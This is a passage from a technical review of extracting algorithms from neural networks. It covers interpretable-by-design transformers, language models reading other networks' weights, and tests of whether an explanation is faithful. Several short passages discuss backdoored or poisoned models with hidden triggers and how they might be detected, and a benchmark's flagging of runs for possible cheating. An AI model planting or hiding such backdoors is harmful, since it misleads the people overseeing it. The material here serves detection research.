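and the remaining discrepancies come from rounding the printed numbers to two decimals. The simplified formula is *x* + *y* − 2*xy*:

| *x* | *y* | *x* + *y* − 2*xy* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

This formula is exactly right for bits, though it is a slightly odd way to write XOR. It expresses a logical rule in ordinary arithmetic because the modules and the formula search worked with arithmetic. For other numbers, it does not compute parity. If *x* is 2 and *y* is 1, for example, it gives −1.

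### What the Discrete Transformer fails to learn

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 24 tasks with whole-number answers, mostly from the MIPS benchmark. The extracted programs were perfect on 20. These are the other four:

| Task | Accuracy of the extracted program | MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | not solved |
| Dividing a binary number by 3 | 0.67 | not solved |
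| Checking whether parentheses balance | 0.98 | not solved |
| Adding binary numbers | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On five other tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, the programs' typical error was below 0.01. MIPS can't handle these tasks because it needs bits or integers.

The Discrete Transformer's overall performance looks similar to that of MIPS, but the choice of tasks makes both methods look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks whose rules don't fit PySR's standard operators, such as checking for palindromes. Majority votes, running maxima and addition modulo 4 to 8 are also missing. The 24 tasks include only three of the 30 that MIPS failed in its own benchmark, and the Discrete Transformer got none of those three completely right.

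The Discrete Transformer's worst failures happened before extraction started. On the magnetic field task, the network's training error was still very large at the end, so it contained no correct program to extract. Yet Michaud and colleagues had trained recurrent networks to perfect accuracy on a test batch for the same task, with only four numbers in their hidden state. Recurrent networks also learned to divide by 3 and to check parentheses. MIPS could not extract programs from the working networks for these three tasks, while the Discrete Transformer was readable but had not learned the tasks.

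Some of its successes are also narrower than they appear. For tasks that need a running record, such as a cumulative sum, the network can read its own earlier answers, so it only has to add the next input to the previous total. The extracted program finds that input by always looking nine places back, which is correct only because every training list has ten numbers. On a list of eleven, it would read the wrong number, whereas the MIPS program for the same task would need only a longer loop.

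Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some expressive power for readability. A task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. Limiting modules to two inputs also prevented one small network from learning the parity of three bits, which it could learn when modules were allowed three inputs. Giving every module more inputs isn't a good general solution, because with four inputs the formulas for some simpler tasks became less accurate.

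In return, the design gives researchers some control over which algorithm training finds. To get the larger of two numbers *x* and *y*, the network normally computes *y* + max(0, *x* − *y*). When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLP modules, it learned to find the larger number with an attention head and copy it. In a simulation of a spring, the network normally calculated each position from the previous two. When they hid those two, it found an equivalent formula that uses the position before them. Researchers could therefore rule out unwanted kinds of solution before training, which they can't easily do with an ordinary network.

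### Language models with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried a looser restriction on small language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, an automatic procedure then removed as much of the network as possible while keeping its ability to do the task.

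One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the part of the network that remained, one neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, and another distinguishes between them. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, where it determines the closing mark. The procedure is complete, and a person can check every connection in it.

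At the same overall performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger models gave a better trade-off between ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The method also does not produce a program. The pruning is automatic, but people still had to work out what the remaining neurons do.

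### Where each method puts the difficulty

Each method makes extraction possible by assuming something about the network, and the stronger assumptions generally lead to more readable results:

| Method | What it assumes | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Someone can run the network on new inputs | A flowchart that imitates most of the answers |
| Omlin and Giles; Weiss and colleagues (2017) | The network is recurrent and its hidden states fall into groups | A table of states and transitions |
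| MIPS | The hidden states are bits or integers, and short formulas connect them | A Python program with a loop |
| Cranmer and colleagues | The network has separate parts with few important inputs | A formula for each part |
| Transformer Programs | Every module reads and writes named variables | A Python program, often with large tables |
| Discrete Transformer | Heads only copy, and modules compute short formulas | A Python program made of copying rules and formulas |
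| Weight-sparse transformers | Each neuron needs only a few connections | A small circuit for people to interpret |

TREPAN and the state-machine methods work on networks that already exist, so extraction doesn't reduce a network's capability, even if it fails. MIPS doesn't reduce accuracy either, but it selects for the smallest network that can do the job, which would be a serious restriction on larger tasks than these.

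The other methods change training so that a successful network is much more likely to be readable. But some of the resulting networks are less successful, as the magnetic field task showed, or need much more compute, as OpenAI's sparse models do. These methods also don't explain networks already in use. A readable model of the quotation-mark task shows one way to do it, but a standard language model may do it differently. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results on linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changes in one have matching effects in the other. If that worked on large models, researchers could study the readable copy and keep the capable original.

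## Can language models do the reverse-engineering?

Even with OpenAI's sparse models, people had to work out what each remaining neuron does. Language models might take over that work, because they can write code, test it and draw on what the field has already published. How well they do depends on which of three abilities the work requires:

- *Recognising* a network means saying what it is for.
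- *Simulating* it means using its weights to work out what it will output for a given input.
- *Recovering its algorithm* means writing down the steps it uses.

For the modular addition network, recognising means saying that it adds modulo 113, simulating means multiplying out its weights for the inputs 100 and 50 to get 37, and recovering the algorithm means describing the waves it uses to add.

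Language models can often recognise a network trained by gradient descent, though they also make confident mistakes. They have simulated only toy networks from reading the weights, with ordinary code doing part of the computation. They have recovered only pieces of algorithms, and the clearest examples are of a kind that people had already described.

### Writing code for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write a Python program for every attention head in four other models, 1,664 heads in all. A program's job is to predict the head's attention pattern, as a table with an entry for each pair of words in a sentence. For each head, the procedure has four steps:

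1. Run the model on simple stories, record the head's attention patterns, and put the strongest 2.5% of the connections into a prompt.
2. Ask Claude Sonnet 4 for a Python function that predicts the pattern from the sentence alone. The function can use standard tools for analysing grammar.
3. Score the function by how much its patterns overlap with the real ones.
4. Show Claude the sentences on which the function did best and worst, ask for one revision, and keep the better version.

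The whole set cost about $150, or roughly nine cents per head.

The overlap score takes the smaller value from each pair of matching entries in the two tables, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger values. Suppose the head puts 0.8 of a word's attention on the first word of the sentence and 0.2 on the previous word, while the program puts all of it on the first word. The smaller values add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 67%, even though the program misses one of the head's two targets.

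Hayes and colleagues matched each head with the best program from the whole collection. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2 Small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, but their appendix gives averages of 61% for GPT-2 Small and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, was harder to fit.

The best program for a head was almost never the one Claude had written for it. In TinyLlama, a program written for another head did better in 99.9% of cases, and the intended programs had an average overlap of only 28%. Claude therefore often failed to explain the head in the prompt. But it produced a varied set of plausible patterns, and much of the success came from searching that set. Many of the best programs attend mainly to the first word.

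Hayes and colleagues tested whether the programs capture what the heads contribute by inserting the predicted patterns into the running models, starting with the best-matched heads. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. On six question-answering benchmarks, the models did about as well as before until the programs had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads.

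These figures look less impressive next to a control in which the researchers silenced the same heads. In TinyLlama, silencing heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did, until about a quarter of the heads were affected. Scores on the question-answering benchmarks were nearly the same under both treatments for up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. The heads that are easiest to describe mostly seem to do very little, such as those that focus on the first word, so replacing them successfully is weak evidence of understanding them.

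In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs gave lower perplexity than silencing the heads at every level tested, which suggests that some of them capture something the models use. The type of pattern also matters. When the researchers gave heads programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of heads had been replaced.

Even a perfect program of this kind would explain only where a head attends. The head's weights still determine what it copies from there, and the MLP layers are unchanged. The program also works directly from the text, while the head works from activations computed by earlier layers, so the two can produce the same attention pattern by different steps.

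### Recognising a network from its weights

Other researchers have given language models the weights themselves. On November 2, 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and collaborators published a blog post about GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, they claimed that Astra could tell from a network's weights alone that the network played Pong. They called reading, repairing and writing weights in this way "weight-space programming". *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists the post's main results, including that Astra named the game for all four game-playing networks without tools or a list of candidates. However, most of the tests had only one to four attempts, and the post reported no controls.

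Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiments in a three-day sprint (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). They report that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance, which shows that their original answers depended on the weights.

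However, much of the information is in the first layer. These networks take in a ten-by-ten board with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If nothing ever appears on a square during training, the weights for that square get no gradient and stay small, so the large weights show where things appeared. Anyone can plot the weights as a heatmap and see, for example, the bottom row where the paddle moves in Breakout.

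To find out whether Astra could read more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games:

| Game | What Astra got right | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | The nine holes and, in all three runs, the name | The player hits a mole by choosing to do nothing |
| An asteroid falling towards a spaceship | The goal on the bottom row and the moving hazards | The ship fires the hazards |
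| A shooter fixed to the middle row | The row and, in one run of three, that "up" and "down" fire shots | Missed shots wrap around the screen |

Astra read the layout instead of guessing it. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with much less training, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it mostly missed the mechanics and called the asteroid game Frogger every time.

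Some of the missing facts may not be in the weights, since a network can dodge bullets without representing who fires them. But the weights should contain information about the action that hits a mole, because the network has to choose it at the right moment. Astra mistook it for an action the network avoids.

### When recognition is a guess

A language model can also recognize a network by knowing which networks people usually train. Kundu tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on networks for four simple control tasks. To hide the differences between the networks, Kundu padded each one to eight inputs and four actions, which happens to be the standard format of a task called LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When the networks had ten inputs and five actions, it named another benchmark of that shape in 21 of 28 attempts.

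Claude did better on four Atari games, naming the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. These networks take the console's 128 bytes of memory as input, so their weights contain no picture of the screen. Claude found which bytes had the largest weights, and for Pong and Breakout it then relied on published lists of what those bytes store. It never recognised Ms. Pac-Man, for which it could not recall a matching list.

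*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) most clearly separates what a language model reads from weights from what it remembers. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all of the roughly 125,000 weights of small image classifiers as text, without tools or class names. One classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs in ten classes. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude identified the dataset with 90% confidence, and in a session with a differently worded question it named all ten classes correctly.

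Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. This doesn't affect how the network processes an image, and its accuracy was unchanged. Claude still found from the weights that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belong together, but it named the outputs as if they were in the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong, mistaking automobile and truck, for example, for deer and horse. Someone who had traced the network from pixels to outputs would not have needed the order to name the classes.

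Claude made a similar mistake with a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It said that the network sorted photographs of animals, and it named the output for trees "frog". Yet some of its calculations were very good. It correctly inferred from the statistics stored in one barely trained network that training had lasted about three steps. Ahmed concludes that Claude combined local arithmetic with assumptions about familiar datasets. Most of these tests ran only once, and following so many weights without a calculator may be too hard for any reader.

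Recognition can still be useful for finding suspicious models. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models and said that one was poisoned, so that a secret keyword made it produce gibberish. Without running any code, Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. It picked correctly in 7 of 10 runs when the poison came only at the end, which could be luck. Astra never found the keyword or described the gibberish.

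*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) turned such tests into a benchmark of 42 tasks. Ten are reading tasks, in which a model may analyse a network's weights with code but may not run the network. They include identifying what a network was trained on, locating induction heads, and finding the concept that fine-tuning taught a model. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 on the reading tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. These scores are lower bounds, because any run that the software flags for possible cheating counts as zero until a person reviews it. A high score shows that a model can recognise networks and find known parts in them, but not that it can write out the procedure a network follows. On tasks that require repairing a network, Opus scored 0.404.

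### Simulating a network step by step

A language model that can run Python can simulate a network exactly by running it, which requires no understanding of the weights. Simulating it by reading the weights is much harder. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to do this for transformers with about 2,000 parameters.

Their method feeds each row of the small network's weights into the language model as if it were a word, labelled with the matrix it comes from. The small network changes at every training step, so the language model can't memorise its answers and has to learn to calculate with weights. The language model first learned to multiply a row of weights by a list of activations and add up the products. Accuracy on this task stayed near chance, 10%, for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%, a pattern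 much like grokking.

Kabra and colleagues next asked the language model to reverse-engineer a whole MLP layer in one forward pass, but its accuracy did not rise above 45%. The language model had learned to ignore the layer's weights and use only the activations going into the layer. A transformer adds the layer's output to these activations, and they are enough on their own to get 45.1% of the answers right.

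Splitting up the calculation solved the problem. The language model now runs five times for each run of the small network, once for each multiplication by a set of weights. Ordinary code applies the other operations and passes the results along. With this arrangement, the answers were 99.0% accurate on small networks the language model had not seen.

This is good evidence that a language model can learn to calculate with weights, but the researchers' code set the order of the steps. The system also only turns inputs into outputs, as the small network does, and doesn't produce an explanation of what the small network does.

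Learning to simulate didn't help much with diagnosis either. Kabra and colleagues trained a second model to answer questions about unusual weights, then used it to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Given one clean and one backdoored network, it would rate the backdoored one as more suspicious about 81% of the time, averaged over four kinds of backdoor. When they started its training from the simulator, this fell to 73%. Learning to simulate improved performance on some questions but reduced it on others.

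### Decompiling a Breakout network

The most complete recovery of an algorithm is from a network with 20,486 weights that plays Breakout. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights and the rules of the game to Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, in separate sessions, and asked for equivalent Python code. They let the models analyse the weights with Python but told them not to run the network or the game. Claude finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

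The two models' explanations of how the network works also agreed. The network ignores the bricks. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column.

But Astra had designed a strategy and then written this network's weights directly, instead of training them by gradient descent, so the network was a compiled program much like those that Tracr produces. Only 815 of its weights were nonzero, and many were in the hundreds, which makes neurons behave like on-off switches. A Breakout network trained in the usual way has almost no zero weights, and half of its weights are smaller than about 0.08. Recovering Astra's program was decompilation in the ordinary sense, because a readable design had existed beforehand.

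Language models are good at writing algorithms into a network's weights when a suitable algorithm is known. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote known algorithms for 13 tasks into transformer weights, and agents in new sessions could rebuild the networks from descriptions of at most 200 words.

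### Formulas for trained networks

Language models have also written accurate formulas for networks trained by gradient descent. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted a relationship in the data for each network to learn. In one case, the risk of death started to rise once a laboratory value exceeded 6. They then asked Astra for a formula that imitates the network.

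Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found a relationship between two laboratory values in only one of three attempts. In the failed attempts, it worked out how the network responds near one typical patient and applied the same straight-line pattern to everyone.

With a tool for running calculations, Astra succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. In 12 of these attempts, the tool returned only the network's predictions and hid its weights, so Astra did not need the weights to succeed. Like TREPAN's decision trees, Astra's formulas imitate a network's predictions without showing how the network computes them.

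### Finding copying heads

The best evidence that a general-purpose language model can read part of an algorithm from trained weights concerns induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Kundu trained three small transformers that read text one character at a time, one each on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, then removed the parts that link the network's numbers to characters. Claude Opus 5.5 received the remaining 7.1 million weights and could do calculations on them in Python, but could not run any part of the network.

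Claude included the right induction head in all 15 attempts. It multiplied the weight matrices of heads in different layers to check whether a later head reads the information that an earlier one writes, which is how the two-step copying procedure works. Kundu measured the heads separately by running the complete networks. In every attempt, each head Claude named copied more strongly than any it left out, although Claude often included a few weak ones.

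In the same attempts, Claude could find a mechanism without recognising what kind of text it worked on. It answered "English" all 15 times, even for the Python and Japanese networks.

Nobody had suggested the method to Claude, but researchers had published it in 2021. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because its training included earlier experiments by people. Kundu's results also show that relying on a known pattern can mislead. The strongest head for looking one character back in the Python network was in the third of its four layers. Claude missed it in all five attempts because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer.

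## How can one tell that an extracted algorithm is the one the network runs?

The programs that Claude and Astra wrote for the Breakout network matched its moves in every test. This is good evidence that the programs play as the network does, but not that they compute their moves in the same way. An extracted algorithm is faithful only if its steps match the network's internal computation, so researchers need tests that do more than compare outputs.

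### Equal answers from different steps

There is more than one way to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits, *x* and *y*, is 1:

- *Either but not both.* Check whether at least one bit is 1, and whether both are. Answer 1 if at least one is but not both.
- *One alone.* Check whether only *x* is 1, and whether only *y* is 1. Answer 1 if either check succeeds.

These procedures agree on all four possible inputs, so no comparison of answers can tell them apart. Now take a small network with two hidden neurons, *u* = max(0, *x* + *y*) and *v* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), which answers 1 if *u* − 2*v* is above 0.5:

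| *x*, *y* | *u* | *v* | *u* − 2*v* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden neurons have the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they don't encode which bit was 1, which rules out *one alone*. *Either but not both* is still possible, because *u* is above zero when at least one bit is 1, and *v* is above zero only when both are.

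*Same behavior, different mechanism* describes a larger pair of this kind, a recurrent network and a chain without loops, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell the two apart, however many are run. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

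The difference matters when people rely on the algorithm beyond the cases they tested. They may apply it to new inputs, such as the longer lists on which the Discrete Transformer's program for running totals fails. They may also use it to edit the network. Someone who believes in *one alone* would look in the XOR network for a part that detects "only *x*", which the network doesn't have. Safety claims are the most demanding case, because a network with a backdoor can behave normally on every input that lacks the trigger. A program that matches it on ordinary inputs would leave out the behaviour people are worried about.

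Matching outputs are enough if someone plans to discard the network and keep the extracted program. They then need to know only whether the program is correct, and they can test or prove that directly.

### Removing, swapping and scrubbing

Ablation is the simplest internal test. Removing *v* from the XOR network makes it output 1 for (1, 1), and removing *u* makes it output 0 for every input. Both neurons therefore affect the output, but ablation does not show what either one computes.

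Ablation can also make a part seem irrelevant when it isn't. If two neurons carry the same signal and either one is sufficient, removing one at a time changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and cites cases in which other pathways in a language model compensated for a removed part. The method of removal matters too. In an experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with values from other inputs.

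An interchange intervention tests what a part of the network computes. As in activation patching, the researcher replaces some activations with those from a second input, then checks whether the answer changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. On (1, 1), the XOR network has *u* = 2 and *v* = 1. Replacing *v* with its value for (1, 0), which is 0, changes the answer to 1. The algorithm *either but not both* predicts this, because at least one bit still appears to be 1 and "both" is now false. It correctly predicts the result of every single-neuron swap in this network. The share of swaps that turn out as predicted is called interchange intervention accuracy.

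Real networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers must first find a mapping between the activations and the algorithm's variables. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, the test is worthless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, such mappings can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. The mapping can in effect recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and write back whatever activations produce the required output. In their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task those models cannot do.

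Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which avoids this result but assumes that networks store variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can. The assumption is therefore reasonable for language models, though unproven.

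Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It changes everything that should *not* matter, all at once, and checks that the network performs as well as before, whereas an interchange intervention typically changes something that should matter. If *u* matters only as a sign that at least one bit is 1, replacing its value for (1, 0) with its value for (1, 1), which is 2, should not change the answer. The score *u* − 2*v* rises from 1 to 2, and the answer is still 1. All four answers stay the same under every replacement of this kind.

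So *either but not both* passes, even though *u* actually counts the ones. Anyone who reused *u* elsewhere as a yes-or-no signal would sometimes get a 2. Comparing scores instead of answers would have exposed the mistake. An explanation can also pass because it is vague. If it claims that every neuron depends on the entire input, it permits no replacements and passes automatically, so a pass means little unless the explanation was specific enough to fail.

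### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* how many explanations can pass such tests. They trained a network to compute XOR and kept it small, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, so that they could try every possible circuit.

Starting from circuits, one study found 85 parts of a network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. These parts had an average of about 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations each. Starting from algorithms, the study tried only two candidates, and both could be matched to the neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 ways in total.

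The neuron *u* in the example above shows that one neuron can have several readings. It takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If only 0 counts as "off", *u* is an OR gate, but if 1 also counts as "off", it is an AND gate.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The count fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, but only up to four gates.

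One reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions despite positing different things. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, that may be all they need. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view but argues for better controls. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. The equivalent control for a neural network is to repeat the whole analysis on a copy with random weights. If the method finds an explanation there too, its success on the trained network is weak evidence.

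Another reply, from *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), is that researchers in mechanistic interpretability treat low-level components as if they were the algorithm's variables. Two neurons that back each other up might be a single variable at a higher level, and then two circuits that each use one of them would not be rival explanations.

Studies that compare circuits directly disagree about whether circuits with different structures carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that its circuits did. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

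XOR is also an extreme case. With only four inputs (apart from some added noise), there is little to rule an explanation out, whereas the account of modular addition had to fit 12,769 inputs and the coefficients in the weights. But size alone does not guarantee a unique answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap, partly because the number of candidate circuits grows so quickly with the size of the network. In real models, alternatives turned out to be common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, according to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*

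There are also cases with a unique answer, at least about which parts of the network are involved. *Same behavior, different mechanism* examined five language models that had GPT-2 Small's architecture and differed only in their random seeds. On the "Mary and John" task, exactly one pair of each model's 144 attention heads was sufficient to carry the answer. GPT-2 Small needed three heads, and a stricter threshold raised the number for some of the other models. Knowing which heads carry the answer doesn't show how the model computes it.

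### Proofs as a test of understanding

Swapping tests use a sample of inputs and a particular way of replacing activations. A proof has to cover every input and assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, as do the guarantees for networks that combine rearrangements. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to grade explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Running a network on all possible inputs proves its accuracy without any explanation, but a good explanation should make a much shorter proof possible. A more faithful explanation should also bring the guaranteed accuracy closer to the actual accuracy.

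"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer. In the paper's explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention that the pair receives. If they are 50 and 45, it gets more than 99%.

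These are three of the 102 types of proof they tried, with averages over all the networks:

| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths, and the small effect of word order | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention that depends mainly on a number's size | about 2 million | 70.2% |

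The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists. The cubic proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For the list 5, 60, 12, 30, it checks lists made from 60, 30 and 5, and lists made from 60, 30 and 12. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network gets all of these right, it also gets the original list right. This works because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 5 and 12 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would alone.

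The sub-cubic proof saves more computation by considering parts of the calculation separately, but this makes its worst-case assumptions more pessimistic. Suppose two parts both depend on the last number in the list. Taking the worst value of each part separately may assume that the last number is 3 in one part and 40 in the other, which is impossible. The researchers reduced this problem by splitting off the average effect of one part before assuming the worst about the remainder, which helps when they know that the part hardly varies with the other numbers. This change raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

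Some of the proofs replace the head's whole table of attention scores with a single pattern, the preference for larger numbers. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees when this simplification was more faithful to the network's actual table. The relationship was only moderate, with an R² of 0.41 even for the type of proof that showed it most clearly.

The main obstacle is noise. The attention table is the product of four smaller tables, each a simple pattern plus small irregularities. When Gross and colleagues simplified the four tables separately, they had to assume that the irregularities combined in the most harmful way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless even though the explanation was as accurate as before. A poor guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or merely that nobody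 can prove that small errors won't add up.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

ARC, which funded this work, thinks that proofs will never scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the difficulty is proving that something has no hidden structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no reason to expect anything else. ARC proposes making a best guess that assumes there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, such a guess came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees did, but it can be wrong if someone has overlooked a pattern.

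ARC calls a figure of this kind a mechanistic estimate, meaning it is deduced from the network's weights rather than inferred from sample runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example where this could help. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to measure the risk. Someone who knows about the three conditions can measure each separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

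ARC judges a mechanistic estimate in two ways. *Error versus compute* compares it with sampling: for the same number of operations, which comes closer to the network's real accuracy? *Surprise accounting* measures how much remains unexplained, in bits. It adds up two quantities:

- the surprise in the explanation, which is one bit for each yes-or-no check that could easily have gone the other way
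- the surprise left over, which measures how unlikely the network's performance still is once one accepts the explanation

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight inputs and always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given "true" or "false", so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the final gate is an OR takes one bit. Since an OR gives "true" three times out of four on random inputs, about 106 bits are left over, for a total of 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two is always true. Checking this takes another 22 bits and leaves nothing to explain, which reduces the total to 23 bits.

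On this view, an explanation is complete when its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that went into producing the network. A lookup table can count as a complete explanation if nothing shorter exists.

### Three networks that find the second-largest number

AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, shows how quickly this standard becomes hard to meet. ARC studied three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

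The network with ten weights and two inputs subtracts one number from the other. Its two scores differ by *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where the positive coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. The answer is right if this difference has the same sign as *x*₀ − *x*₁. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to check this. In the other two, the coefficients must be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only when the two numbers are very close together. A geometric calculation gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

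The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden states is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients nearly match in two regions | 22 |

Training probably had to make those coefficients match, so ARC considers the network fully understood. But checking every region would not work for much longer lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially.

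A network with 32 weights and four hidden neurons, which takes three numbers as input, is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region, and its estimate of the network's accuracy was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. Using its analysis, ARC also built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate, which suggests that it had understood what the network was approximating.

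**432 weights, ten numbers.** Besides the running maximum, ARC found several features in this network that it calls leave-one-out maxima. Each is the largest number in the list when one particular entry is ignored. For 4, 9, 2, 7 they are:

| Entry ignored | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of the rest | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

Ignoring an entry makes a difference only if it is the largest, and what remains is then the second-largest number, here 7. One neuron holds the maximum without the newest entry. Two others hold the maximum without the second-newest and without the third-newest, each minus the newest number. (As before, zero stands in if every number is negative.)

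ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But it needs 22 hidden neurons to the trained network's 16, and most of the trained neurons have no known counterpart in it. The hand-built network proves that the method works, but it doesn't show that the trained network uses it throughout. ARC also had no way to account for the errors in its approximate descriptions, so it could not use those descriptions to estimate the network's accuracy well. ARC said that matching the efficiency of sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough, and invited other researchers to try.

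Some people who took up the challenge have described more of the network. For example, four of its neurons roughly follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. But such formulas come from observing the neurons as the network runs, and ARC's challenge requires deducing the accuracy from the weights.

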